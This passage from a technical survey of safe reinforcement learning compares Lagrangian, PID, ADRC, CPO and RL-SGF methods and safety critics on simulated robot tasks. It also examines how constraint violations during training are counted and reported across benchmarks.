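λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I Σe + K_D Δe),

where Σe is the sum of all excesses so far and Δe is the latest change. The integral term is the plain multiplier. The proportional term raises the penalty as soon as cost is over budget and removes it as soon as cost is back, and the derivative term responds while cost is still rising.

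These additions can dampen the swings, but training still has to go over budget. Once cost stays steady at the budget, e and Δe are both zero, so the whole multiplier has to come from the sum. In the worked example, the excesses would still have to add up to 2/K_I.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, adapted another control technique, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). Their multiplier steers cost toward a target that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly down to the budget d. An observer uses recent costs to estimate how much cost is drifting for reasons other than the multiplier, such as policy changes or noise, and adds this estimate to the multiplier. The resulting rule is nearly a PID multiplier applied to the gap between cost and the moving target, with gains that the method recomputes during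 training.

The moving target permits breaches early in training by design. If it starts at 45 contacts and moves at a rate of 0.1 per update, it is still at about 40 after ten updates and reaches 25.8 after fifty. A robot that followed it exactly would accumulate an excess of about 400, twice that under the plain multiplier with η = 0.01. The technique is meant to prevent abrupt corrections and the repeated breaches that follow them.

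Zhang and colleagues compared the three multipliers on simulated robots with a budget of 25 and five random seeds per task. In CarButton, for example, a car must press the right button while avoiding hazards and moving obstacles. All runs started with a multiplier of 0.001, so the penalty was almost zero at first. The table gives the share of training episodes whose cost exceeded the budget when the agent learned with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.

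| Task | Plain | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 89.8% | 85.1% | 50.2% |
| RacecarGoal | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% |
| RacecarPush | 57.9% | 70.8% | 47.3% |
| CarCircle | 46.7% | 52.8% | 21.4% |
| AntGoal | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

On CarButton, the average cost per episode across the whole of training was 84 with the plain multiplier, 69 with PID and 34 with ADRC, so all three methods exceeded the budget of 25 on average. A single episode above 25 is not necessarily a breach.

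The evidence for PID is mixed. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it did worse than the plain multiplier on RacecarPush and CarCircle, but they used the same default gains for every task, and PID controllers are sensitive to these gains. In a separate test by Belouadah and colleagues on CarButton, the PID agent still had a cost of 32.7 in the last 100 rounds of training, while the agent with the plain multiplier had fallen to 25.8.

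ADRC has the lowest figures in the table, but its advantage depends on the learning algorithm and the task. With DDPG and TD3, which relearn from stored transitions, about 99% of CarButton episodes were over the cost limit whichever multiplier Zhang and colleagues used. Elsewhere, part of the improvement comes from greater caution. On Hopper, a simulated leg with a speed limit, they trained an agent with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which restricts how far each update can move the policy. The share of episodes over the cost limit was 39.3% with PID and 0.9% with ADRC, but ADRC also earned about a quarter less reward, and its average cost was less than half the limit.

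Zhang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. In one set of runs on RacecarGoal, 33% of episodes exceeded the limit with the full method, 54% without the observer's gain and 65% without the moving target, compared with 79% for PID. The moving target's gradual start therefore seems to contribute at least as much as the observer's estimate of the disturbance.

Belouadah and colleagues kept the multiplier and added a second penalty, which grows with the current excess and is zero when cost is within the budget. It acts during the policy update itself, so it doesn't have to build up first. Suppose that in the worked example it adds 0.1 times the excess to λ. At λ = 0 the robot then settles at an excess of 10 instead of 20, since 20 − 10 × (0.1 × 10) = 10. A step size of 0.2, which made cost alternate forever without the second penalty, now raises λ from 0 to exactly 2, and the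 total excess is 10.

CSPO weakens the penalty where a small change in the policy has a large effect on cost, to avoid overshooting, and strengthens it where the effect is small. It ended training on CarButton with a cost of 23.4, within the budget. The CSPO paper also reports that the method breaches the budget rarely and recovers quickly, but its count of breaches starts only after the first 30% of training, which leaves out the period when a multiplier that starts near zero has to rise.

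### Predicting the cost of an update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel introduced in 2017, adds a cost budget d to TRPO. It picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that are close to the current policy π_k and have a predicted cost of at most d.

The prediction uses the *cost advantage* of an action, which is the additional future cost to expect from taking that action instead of following the current policy. It also uses a *discount factor* γ, slightly below 1, which gives a cost t steps ahead the weight γ^t. An exact formula for the change in cost exists:

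J_c(π) − J_c(π_k) = (average cost advantage of π's actions) / (1 − γ).

The average is over the states that the new policy π would visit. The agent hasn't run π yet, so CPO averages over the states that π_k visited.

This substitution can go wrong even if the new policy differs only slightly from the old one. For example, the robot might drive down the middle of a corridor until an update makes it steer slightly further left at every step. The predicted cost hardly changes, because a slight left turn is harmless in the middle of the corridor. But the turns add up and take the robot to the wall, where it has recorded no data.

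CPO limits the error by limiting the difference between the two policies. It measures this difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and keeps its average over states below a constant δ. If the estimates are exact, the cost of the next policy satisfies

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state.

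With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the added term is about 0.141 × 0.099 / 0.0001, or 140. The bound therefore rules out no possible cost, because the discounted cost of an episode can't exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, even if the robot touches a wall at every step. To reduce the added term to 1, δ would have to be about 20,000 times smaller, and the policy would barely change from one update to the next. An ε of 0.1 is also optimistic, because the advantage is already about 1 in a state where the new policy always causes one additional collision.

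The bound applies to an idealised update. Mestres and colleagues point out that the practical version of CPO uses first-order approximations of reward and cost, and may breach the budget during training.

How often CPO exceeds its budget depends on the task. In navigation tests by Mestres and colleagues, more than 99.7% of CPO's policies met the constraint, much better than the bound suggests. Belouadah and colleagues measured a cost of 33.3 for CPO at the end of training on CarButton, well over the budget of 25, but only 19.6 on a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit. CPO also finished over budget in the 2019 Safety Gym tests.

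Jain, Kolb and Ravichandar (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, compared CPO with a penalty method. A simulated robot hand with 24 joints, pretrained on 25 human demonstrations, had to pick up a ball and move it to a goal. While reaching for the ball, the hand was supposed to stay inside a cylinder around the straight line between hand and ball. Training with CPO produced fewer violations than training with either plain TRPO or TRPO with a penalty for each violation, at all three cylinder widths they tried, although CPO needed more training data. The penalty was only 0.01 per violation, and they report no other size, so the comparison doesn't show that CPO would beat a well-chosen penalty.

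### Keeping each update within the remaining margin

The method that Mestres and colleagues propose, RL-SGF, makes a more cautious prediction than CPO and also specifies how much data it needs. Let θ be the numbers that define the current policy, such as the weights of a neural network, and let V(θ) be its expected discounted cost minus the budget, so that V is negative within the budget. RL-SGF considers only new values y that satisfy

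αhV(θ) + ∇V(θ)·(y − θ) + ‖y − θ‖²/(2h) ≤ 0,

where α and h are positive constants and ∇V(θ) is the slope of V. Among these it picks the one that promises the most reward, with a deduction for large steps.

The slope term predicts how V will change, and the squared term adds an allowance for the possibility that V curves upwards. If h is small enough, the allowance always exceeds the true curvature, and it follows that

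V(y) ≤ (1 − αh)V(θ).

With αh = 0.5, a policy 10 below the budget can only be followed by one at least 5 below it. The agent can approach its budget but not exceed it, and there is no need to wait for a multiplier to rise.

This argument assumes exact values of V and its slope, whereas the agent has to estimate both from N episodes with the current policy. Mestres and colleagues prove that the next policy is within budget with probability at least 1 − 2δ if

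N > max{2σ² ln(1/δ), 2nσ′² ln(n/δ)} / M².

Here δ is a chosen error probability, unrelated to the δ in CPO, and n is the number of policy parameters. The constants σ and σ′ limit how much a single episode can contribute to the estimates of V and of its slope. M is the room for error, which for a small step is about (1 − αh) times the estimated distance below the budget. An agent with half as much room needs four times as many episodes. The formula applies to a policy that already appears safe. If the policy is slightly over budget, a similar condition ensures that the next policy is probably within budget.

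These numbers can be very large. In the first navigation test, the discounted cost of an episode could reach about 32, but no policy could be more than 0.32 below the limit. With that test's settings, M is below about 0.16 for small steps, and with δ = 0.05 the first expression alone requires more than 200,000 episodes per update. Even then, each update could have up to a 10% chance of failure, and the test consisted of 1,500 updates.

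Mestres and colleagues in fact ran 100 episodes per update for this robot and 200 for the two-wheeled one, and 99.96% and 99.83% of RL-SGF's policies met the constraint. When they varied the number for the first robot, fewer than 0.4% of policies were unsafe even with 10 episodes per update, and none were with 400. They think their formula may therefore be too cautious for this task. CPO did almost as well, with 99.88% and 99.72%, a difference of about one policy in 1,500 for the first robot. RL-SGF also earned more reward than CPO, especially with the two-wheeled robot.

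The constraint in these tests was fairly loose. Mestres and colleagues calculate, ignoring discounting, that a policy that meets the constraint in the first test avoids collisions with a probability of at least 50%. The same calculation gives no guarantee for the two-wheeled robot. The cost also grew gradually as the robot approached an obstacle, which gave the agent some warning before a collision.

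For the first robot, Mestres and colleagues built a safe starting policy by hand, with arrows pointing away from each obstacle, so they had to know where the obstacles were. For the two-wheeled robot, a safe policy other than standing still was hard to find, so they started with a random policy, which was usually unsafe.

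## How training violations are counted and how many occur

An agent violates constraints during training because it has not yet discovered a hazard or because its multiplier has not yet risen. The number of violations researchers report also depends on how they count them, and common measures can rank the same two training runs in opposite orders.

### Two invented training runs

Suppose the budget is 10 violations per episode, every episode lasts 100 steps, and the robot changes its policy after each episode. Run A lasts nine episodes. In the first, the robot drives into a forbidden area and stays there for 50 steps. In each of the other eight, it commits 4 isolated violations. Run B lasts six episodes, with 11 violations in each and never more than 3 in a row.

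| Measure | Run A | Run B | Safer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative count | 82 | 66 | B |
| Cost rate | 0.091 | 0.110 | A |
| Share of policies over budget | 11% | 100% | A |
| Expected maximum consecutive cost steps | 0.064 | 0.030 | B |

The cumulative count is the total number of violations during training, and the cost rate ρ is that number divided by the number of training steps (900 for run A, 600 for run B). The share of policies over budget uses each episode's count as the expected cost of the policy that produced it. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) introduced the last measure, EMCC, which averages the longest unbroken stretch of violations as a fraction of the episode.

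Which run is safer depends on how violations cause damage. If each one scratches the paint, 82 violations are worse than 66. If the forbidden area is hot enough to melt a cable, the 50 consecutive steps in run A could destroy the robot, while 3 steps at a time might do no damage.

The share of policies over budget doesn't reflect the size of a breach. Run A exceeds the budget once, by 40, and run B exceeds it six times, by 1 each time. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the average excess in the episodes that go over. The share also depends on which part of training it covers. Belouadah and colleagues start counting after the first 30% of training, so they would not count run A's only breach.

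Zhang and colleagues count each episode that exceeds the limit, while Belouadah and colleagues compare the average cost of a whole round of training with the budget. These counts can differ because, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes, a budget on expected cost does not guarantee safety in individual episodes.

### How a long run dilutes early harm

Ray and colleagues recommended the cost rate as the measure of safety during training. If training takes N steps and the average episode lasts T_ep steps, there are N/T_ep episodes. The average cost per episode is therefore

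total cost / (N/T_ep) = ρ·T_ep,

and the average episode in training is within budget if ρ·T_ep ≤ d. With their budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, ρ can be at most 0.025.

They preferred to count all costs, not only the excess over budget, because equal total costs usually mean equal risk. Dividing by the number of steps makes runs of different lengths easier to compare. They called the choice "potentially controversial" and acknowledged that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same rate as a steady one, and that the average over a very long run can hide what happened at its beginning.

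Run A shows the second weakness. After six episodes it has 70 violations, so ρ·T_ep is 11.7, which is over the budget of 10 and worse than run B. Three more episodes add 12 violations, but ρ·T_ep improves to 9.1, which is within budget.

The share of training spent over budget depends on the length of the run, which varies widely between studies. Ray and colleagues trained most of their robots for 10 million steps, whereas Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained theirs for 500 million in *CRAX*, a benchmark that runs its simulations on graphics processors. If an agent spends its first million steps over budget, those steps make up 10% of the shorter run but only 0.2% of the longer one.

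Unequal episode lengths cause a different problem, because an agent that falls over after 20 steps can't exceed a budget of 25 violations per episode, even if it breaks the rule at every step. *On-Policy Algorithms*, the results page of the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, includes agents trained with early termination, which ends an episode once its cost reaches the limit. On several navigation tasks, these agents have a final cost of exactly 25.00, with no variation. They comply with the budget because the episode ends at that cost. If an episode ended after 200 steps, its cost rate would be 0.125 per step, five times the rate of an agent that spreads 25 violations over 1,000 steps.

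A unit of cost also means different things in different tasks. In Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, cost can come from touching a hazard, moving an object, leaving a safe region or exceeding a speed limit, and *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes that its scale depends on the task. In CRAX, some costs increase as the robot moves further into a hazard. Adding up costs from different tasks therefore doesn't give a meaningful number of violations.

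### Measuring consecutive violations

To calculate EMCC, Eckel and colleagues group the training episodes into batches, each collected with one policy. For each episode τ they divide m_τ, the longest unbroken stretch of costly steps, by the episode's length l_τ. The highest value in a batch D is

MCC_D = max (m_τ / l_τ) over all episodes τ in D,

and EMCC is the average of MCC_D over all batches. In the invented log each batch is a single episode, so run A scores (0.50 + 8 × 0.01)/9 = 0.064.

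This average can also understate harm early in training. Eckel and colleagues therefore calculate it separately for each third of training, using only the highest tenth of the batch values in that third. Even with all batch values included, the average for the first third of run A is 0.17.

The EMCC measure was tested in Circle2D, a small simulated world where an agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a circle, but most of the circle is forbidden. Episodes last up to 50 steps, the cost budget is 5, and each algorithm trained for a million steps with three random seeds. On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC, which constrains the average cost of the worst half of outcomes, both had a cost rate of 0.11. Early in training, their EMCC values were similar, at 0.47 for CPO and 0.56 for WCSAC. In the last third, CPO's was 0.20, or about 10 unsafe steps in a row, while WCSAC's was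 still 0.50, or about 25.

By this measure, CPO explored more safely. But its final policy had a cost of 8.28, well over the budget, while WCSAC's had a cost of 0.01.

EMCC is unsuitable as the only measure. An episode with a violation on every second step has the same longest stretch of consecutive violations as an episode with a single violation. An agent can also achieve a low EMCC by breaking the rule efficiently. On an easier level, TRPO with a Lagrangian multiplier learned to drive straight through the forbidden area. It had the lowest EMCC of all five algorithms in the last two thirds of training, at 0.22, but also the highest cost rate, at 0.24, and its final cost was nearly twice the budget. Eckel and colleagues advise reading EMCC together with the cost curve, because the curve reveals such cases.

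Their comparison is also biased against CPO and TRPO. A batch contains ten or more episodes for these two algorithms but only one for the other three, and the worst of ten episodes is usually worse than a single episode.

### Safety Gym

The 2019 experiments by Ray and colleagues covered 18 environments. A point robot, a wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo each had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, with either a few hazards or many. The layout changed in every episode, so an agent couldn't memorise where the hazards were. The point robot and the car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with a budget of 25 and three seeds per environment.

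Of the five algorithms, PPO and TRPO ignored cost. Two others were the same two with a Lagrangian multiplier added, and the fifth was CPO. The table gives each algorithm's averages relative to unconstrained PPO.

| Algorithm | Final return | Final violation | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
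| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

For return and cost rate, Ray and colleagues divided each result by PPO's result in the same environment. For the final violation they divided the excess over budget by PPO's excess:

max(0, J_c − 25) / (J_c of PPO − 25).

If PPO finished with 125 unsafe steps per episode, a value of 0.026 would mean 2.6 unsafe steps per episode over budget, or 27.6 in total. PPO-Lagrangian therefore finished close to the budget, but over the whole of training it incurred about a quarter as much cost as an agent that had no reason to avoid hazards. CPO earned more than three times the return of PPO-Lagrangian, but it stayed well over budget and incurred over two and a half times as much cost in training.

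The gap between 0.026 and 0.245 arises partly because the final violation counts only cost above the budget, while the cost rate also includes cost within it. In OmniSafe's results for Safety-Gymnasium, unconstrained PPO finishes with a cost of 58 on one car task and 374 on another. An agent exactly at its budget of 25 throughout training would have a relative cost rate of roughly 0.43 on the first task and 0.07 on the second. An average of 0.245 therefore doesn't show how often PPO-Lagrangian was over budget.

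The final policy indicates little about how much harm occurred during training. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian finished at a relative violation of 0.021 and a return of 0.0, so it had learned almost nothing useful, yet it still incurred about a fifth of PPO's cost during training.

### Safe final policies and unsafe training

Later experiments show this more directly. Eckel and colleagues trained five algorithms on Hopper, the simulated leg with a speed limit, for 10 million steps, with a budget of 25 and three seeds. The total cost in the table is the cost rate multiplied by the number of steps. SAC-Lagrangian, which uses a multiplier, and SAC-LB, which uses a penalty that rises steeply near the limit, also reuse stored transitions.

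| Algorithm | Cost rate | Total cost in training | EMCC, first third | EMCC, last third | Final cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 1.7 million | 0.85 | 0.24 | 15.1 |
| CPO | 0.12 | 1.2 million | 0.79 | 0.18 | 18.7 |
| WCSAC | 0.19 | 1.9 million | 0.69 | 0.54 | 74.6 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.72 | 7.2 million | 0.61 | 0.97 | 264.9 |
| SAC-LB | 0.73 | 7.3 million | 0.76 | 0.90 | 369.3 |

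TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO both finished training within the cost budget, but they exceeded the speed limit on more than a million steps along the way. WCSAC's cost rate was nearly the same as TRPO-Lagrangian's, but its final cost was about three times the budget.

A method can also keep its average cost within the budget during training but end with a policy that exceeds it. On a navigation task with the same budget, number of steps and seeds, CPO's cost rate in training was 0.01, or about 10 per 1,000-step episode, well within the budget. Its final policy had a cost of 42.6. Eckel and colleagues measured that final cost over only ten episodes, so it may be partly bad luck.

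*MC-CPO* (2026) reports an extreme case from a simulated tutoring system. One agent trained without a constraint and had its actions filtered only at evaluation. Over ten seeds, its training was identical to that of an agent with no filter, with violations in nearly every episode. Inspecting only its filtered behaviour would not reveal this. A budget method brought the violation rate close to zero after an initial period, but its return was 0.6 instead of almost 1.

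The type of rule also affects the number of violations. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes an agent that tries promising actions but limits their estimated cost. On tasks with a speed limit, this kept the cost during training below the budget. In navigation tasks, where obstacles are sparse, the agent underestimated cost early on and exceeded its budget. The paper attributes this mainly to the poor estimates rather than the exploration, which fits the earlier example of a shortcut that rarely leads to a collision.

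Many benchmark tables still report only results from the end of training. OmniSafe lists final rewards and costs after 10 million steps, with a cost budget of 25, and its benchmark script uses five seeds. CPO finished within the budget on all six speed-limit tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian on five. On the eight navigation tasks, PPO-Lagrangian finished within the budget on three and CPO on none. These results don't show how many violations occurred earlier in training. Zhang and colleagues instead count the episodes that exceed the limit throughout training.

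Belouadah and colleagues measured how quickly training returns to the budget after a breach. With a budget of 25 and five seeds, their method, CSPO, took 2 to 7 training rounds on average to recover on three simulated walking and running robots. It recovered more slowly where it weakens its penalty to avoid overshooting.

### Tests of fixed penalties

The Safety Gym experiments did not include a fixed penalty, so they can't show whether budget methods cause fewer violations than penalty methods. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues tested a fixed-penalty method, PPOCost, which subtracts cost from the reward. They trained it, six other safe reinforcement learning methods and unconstrained PPO on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a budget of 25 and ten seeds.

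| Method | Easy tasks within budget | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| PPOCost | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

These figures are for final policies. A fixed penalty was nearly enough on the easy tasks but not on the harder ones, where it could not increase as the multiplier could. PPO-Lagrangian's caution reduced its reward. Among the methods that stayed within budget, it earned the highest reward on only two of the 24 tasks.

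The comparison favours PPO-Lagrangian in one respect, because it adjusts its multiplier using the budget of 25, while PPOCost does not use the budget in training. A penalised agent can exceed the budget simply because its designer chose a penalty that corresponds to a different budget.

In an earlier test, Kiemel and Kröger (2021, *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*) trained a simulated industrial arm to move its seven joints as fast as possible without ever exceeding their limits. They tried two penalties: a hard one that set the reward to zero whenever a joint exceeded its position or speed limit, and a soft one that reduced the reward gradually once a joint passed half of either limit. They then ran each trained network for 1,000 trajectories of five seconds.

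| Decisions per second | Method | Average speed, as a share of the limit | Trajectories with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Hard penalty | 0.71 | 52.7% |
| 240 | Soft penalty | 0.51 | 8.0% |
| 240 | Calculated safe range | 0.91 | 0% |
| 20 | Hard penalty | 0.58 | 41.5% |
| 20 | Soft penalty | 0.44 | 1.2% |
| 20 | Calculated safe range | 0.88 | 0% |

With the hard penalty, joints reached up to 1.69 times their speed limit. The soft penalty penalized the agent before it reached a limit, which reduced violations but made the arm slower. Kiemel and Kröger conclude that penalties distort the task because they keep the arm away from limits it has to approach to move fast.

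Their own method, the calculated safe range, works like a shield. Before each decision, it uses the equations of motion to calculate which accelerations are safe and checks that a safe choice will remain at every later step. The network can choose only within that range, so even random actions keep every joint within its limits. The protection therefore doesn't depend on training.

The violation rates in this test were measured after training, so they don't count violations during training. A network that still exceeds its limits in half of its trajectories probably didn't respect them earlier either. The hard penalty was also weak. Because the lowest possible reward was zero, the agent could lose no more than that step's reward for a violation. An arm that swings slightly too far at the end of each fast movement may lose very little. Kiemel and Kröger report no results with a larger penalty,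 so the test doesn't show that every hard penalty would fail.

### Unfair comparisons

The methods in Kiemel and Kröger's comparison also have different information. Their safe range uses the exact limits and motion of every joint, while the penalised networks have to learn both from rewards. The result is good evidence for using such information where it is available, but not of how well an agent can learn without it.

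Tuning can also change how algorithms rank. Ray and colleagues tuned their algorithms by hand and warned that the results weren't the best each could achieve. They also left out a learned failure predictor that had been part of CPO's original tests. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues changed a general PPO setting that limits how much an update can alter the policy. On a task where a robot pushes a block, this raised the reward of PPO-Lagrangian and two other methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of the previous leader. PPO-Lagrangian's final cost stayed close to the budget under most settings.

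Using few seeds adds uncertainty. When Tomilin and colleagues repeated their easy tasks with up to 20 seeds, the 95% confidence interval of a final score extended about 40% either side of the mean with three seeds and 22% with five. Ray and colleagues used three seeds, as did Eckel and colleagues. The Safety Gym totals are more reliable than those intervals imply because they are averaged over 18 environments, but a difference such as 0.245 against 0.265 is still too small to rank two algorithms.

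How researchers average results across seeds matters especially when they measure safety. On a task where a car presses buttons, OmniSafe's table gives PPO-Lagrangian a final cost of 55.5, with a standard deviation of 89.6. Belouadah and colleagues used the same library and report 25.8 for a car-and-button task, but their figure is the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This makes comparisons of typical performance more stable, but it can exclude a run in which the agent collides very often.

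A low count may also exclude violations that happened before counting began. An agent can start with a safety critic trained on recorded accidents, or with a shield whose designers learned about the hazards from earlier failures. It may then commit few or no violations during its own training, while the count for a penalised agent that starts without such prior knowledge includes all of its violations.

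## How a safety critic predicts violations

Penalties and budgets change an agent's behaviour only after it has incurred costs. Before the agent takes an action, a safety critic estimates the chance that the action will lead to a violation later. The critic still has to learn from violations, but each one also provides information about the states that led up to it.

### How one violation raises earlier estimates

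The critic is a function Q(s, a) of a state and an action. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, and Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define it by the same recursion:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q(s′, a′)].

Here c is 1 if s is a forbidden state and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the policy takes there. The episode ends in a forbidden state, so the rest of the formula is zero and Q is 1. In any other state, Q is the average Q at the next step multiplied by γ_risk, a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ_risk were 1, Q would be the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state.

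Suppose the robot drives straight at a wall, γ_risk is 0.675, and every score starts at 0. The robot hits the wall once and stores the trip. Each training pass then recomputes the stored steps' scores from those of the previous pass. The first pass sets the score at the wall to 1, and the second sets the score one step before it to 0.675. The third pass gives 0.675² = 0.456 two steps before the wall, and the fourth gives 0.308 three steps before it. A neural network approaches these values more gradually and also changes its scores for similar states the robot has never visited.

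If the agent intervenes whenever a score exceeds 0.45, it reacts when a collision is certain in two steps but not when one is certain in three. A robot that needs three steps to brake would get this warning too late.

The score also combines how likely a violation is with how soon it would happen, so the threshold of 0.45 isn't a 45% limit on risk. A 60% chance of hitting the wall at the next step, with no danger after that, scores 0.6 × 0.675 = 0.405, so the robot goes ahead. A collision two steps ahead has to be almost 99% likely to trigger an intervention.

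### Early warning and false alarms

A certain collision k steps ahead scores γ_risk^k, so a higher γ_risk gives an earlier warning. But it also adds up more of the small risks of ordinary driving. Suppose the robot is in a long, narrow passage where it has a 2% chance of hitting the wall at every step, however carefully it drives. Solving the recursion gives a score of

Q = 0.02γ_risk / (1 − 0.98γ_risk).

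| γ_risk | Warning before a certain collision, with a threshold of 0.45 | Score in the narrow passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.675 | 2 steps | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 79 steps | 0.66 |

With γ_risk at 0.99, every action in the passage exceeds the threshold, although 98% of steps are harmless. The robot will probably hit the wall eventually, so the estimate is not wrong, but it doesn't help the robot choose between actions. Lowering the threshold has a similar drawback, because actions with only a small risk then exceed it too.

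Thananjeyan and colleagues found in navigation tasks that when γ_risk was too high, risk spread across the map until safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart. They chose values between 0.5 and 0.85, with thresholds between 0.05 and 0.35. These settings give two to eight steps of warning when a violation is certain. *Bresa* (2025), which deals with robots that touch and push objects, also uses a separate discount factor for the critic, because risk depends on shorter-term effects than the task does.

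### What an agent does with the score

Many policies sample actions from a probability distribution, so an agent can respond to a high score by sampling another action. This works only if the policy gives safe actions a reasonable probability. If each sample has a 10% chance of being safe, 100 samples will almost certainly include a safe action, but if the chance is 1%, there is a 37% chance that all 100 are unsafe.

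The agent can instead switch to a separate policy trained to get out of danger, as in Recovery RL and Bresa. This can help when the task policy proposes no safe action, provided the separate policy can reach safety.

A designer can also use the critic's score during training, as the cost in a Lagrangian method. This makes the policy less likely to choose risky actions in future, but does not block the action it is about to take. The next method combines this Lagrangian constraint with redrawing actions.

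### Conservative Safety Critics

If an action is missing from the data, an ordinary critic may give it a low score for no good reason. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore train the critic to overestimate risk. They assume only a signal that is 1 at a catastrophic failure, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

α(E_data[Q(s, a)] − E_π[Q(s, a)]) + ½E_data[(Q(s, a) − target)²].

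The squared term is standard and pulls each score toward its target, the right-hand side of the recursion. The term with α lowers the scores of actions in the data and raises those of actions that the current policy would choose in the same states. The two effects cancel for an action that the policy chooses exactly as often as it occurs in the data.

If each score could vary independently, the minimum would be at

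Q(s, a) = target + α(π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses a, and β(a|s) is the share of a among the recorded actions in s. For an action absent from the data, β is 0 and no target holds the score down, so it rises to the cap of 1 that Bharadhwaj and colleagues impose.

However, the formula also lowers the score of any action that the policy now chooses less often than the data did. Suppose two actions each make up half of the data, and the policy chooses them 90% and 10% of the time. With α = 0.5, the value they used, the first action's score is 0.4 too high and the second's is 0.4 too low. The average over the policy's choices is still 0.32 too high. The critic therefore overestimates the policy's risk on average, but it may underestimate the risk of an action the policy has learned to avoid. In their experiments the agent did about equally well with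 α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5, which suggests the exact amount of overestimation mattered little.

While exploring, the agent draws actions from its policy until one has a score of at most

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V̂),

where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and V̂ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and V̂ = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent failure rate is 3% or more, the threshold is zero or negative and hardly any action can pass. The threshold is also zero in the first round, because V̂ starts out equal to χ.

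If none of 100 sampled actions is acceptable, the agent takes the one with the lowest score. When failures are frequent, the method therefore mostly picks the action that looks least risky instead of enforcing a limit.

### The bound on failure probability

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ω, each update produces a policy whose probability of failure is at most

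χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)γε_C/(1 − γ)².

The starting point is χ, the failure probability the designer permits. The sampling error ζ is included because the agent only estimates how often its previous policy failed. A policy that fails in 3% of episodes has a 22% chance of completing 50 episodes without a failure, and would then look perfectly safe. More data reduces ζ, and requiring more certainty (a smaller ω) increases it.

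Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage of the policy's actions. It lowers the bound because an agent that overestimates risk stays further from the limit. The last term is CPO's allowance for a change of policy, with ε_C in place of ε.

The last term is about 2,800 with the experiments' settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 and the paper's worst case of ε_C = 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is useful only if Δ is about 28, which would cancel almost all of that term. But Δ can be at most 2 if true and estimated risks both lie between 0 and 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at these settings.

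The proof also assumes that every action passes the test against ε. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the 100-draw limit breaks this assumption early in training, while the critic is inaccurate.

They also prove that if χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t during training, total failures grow no faster than √(SAT), where S, A and T are the numbers of states, actions and training steps. This bound would be close to Xiong and colleagues' lower bound, which grows with √(ST). But the proof again requires Δ to be large enough to cancel the last term.

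### Results in five simulated tasks

| Task | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| A point robot crosses a maze with traps | it spends 25 steps of an episode in traps |
| A car crosses a similar maze | it spends its whole allowance of steps in traps |
| A robot arm pushes an upright block to a goal | the block topples |
| A robot arm pushes a block to a goal | the block's centre leaves a marked rectangle |
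| A four-legged Laikago robot walks as fast as it can | the robot falls |

Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared their method against CPO, TRPO with and without a penalty of 10 per failure, and a safety critic that measures its uncertainty by the disagreement among 20 networks. They trained each method with four random seeds.

The conservative critic reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with comparable or better reward. That maximum is the only reduction the paper gives as a number, and it shows results for the separate tasks only as curves. CPO and the 20-network critic also came close to zero failures, but later, so the conservative critic's main advantage was in early training.

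In the maze tasks, the failure count leaves out most contact with hazards. The point robot could spend 24 steps in traps in every episode without a recorded failure. For the Laikago robot, every method started from a controller that could already stand. On tasks where it is hard to keep the robot stable, Bharadhwaj and colleagues expect their approach to fail without additional assumptions.

A stricter χ led to fewer failures and slower learning. Even with χ = 0 there were quite a few failures, which they attribute mainly to the critic's errors early in training. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. They state that zero failures is impossible when the agent learns purely online. Even a conservative critic can only reduce the number of repeated failures.

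### Too few violations to learn from

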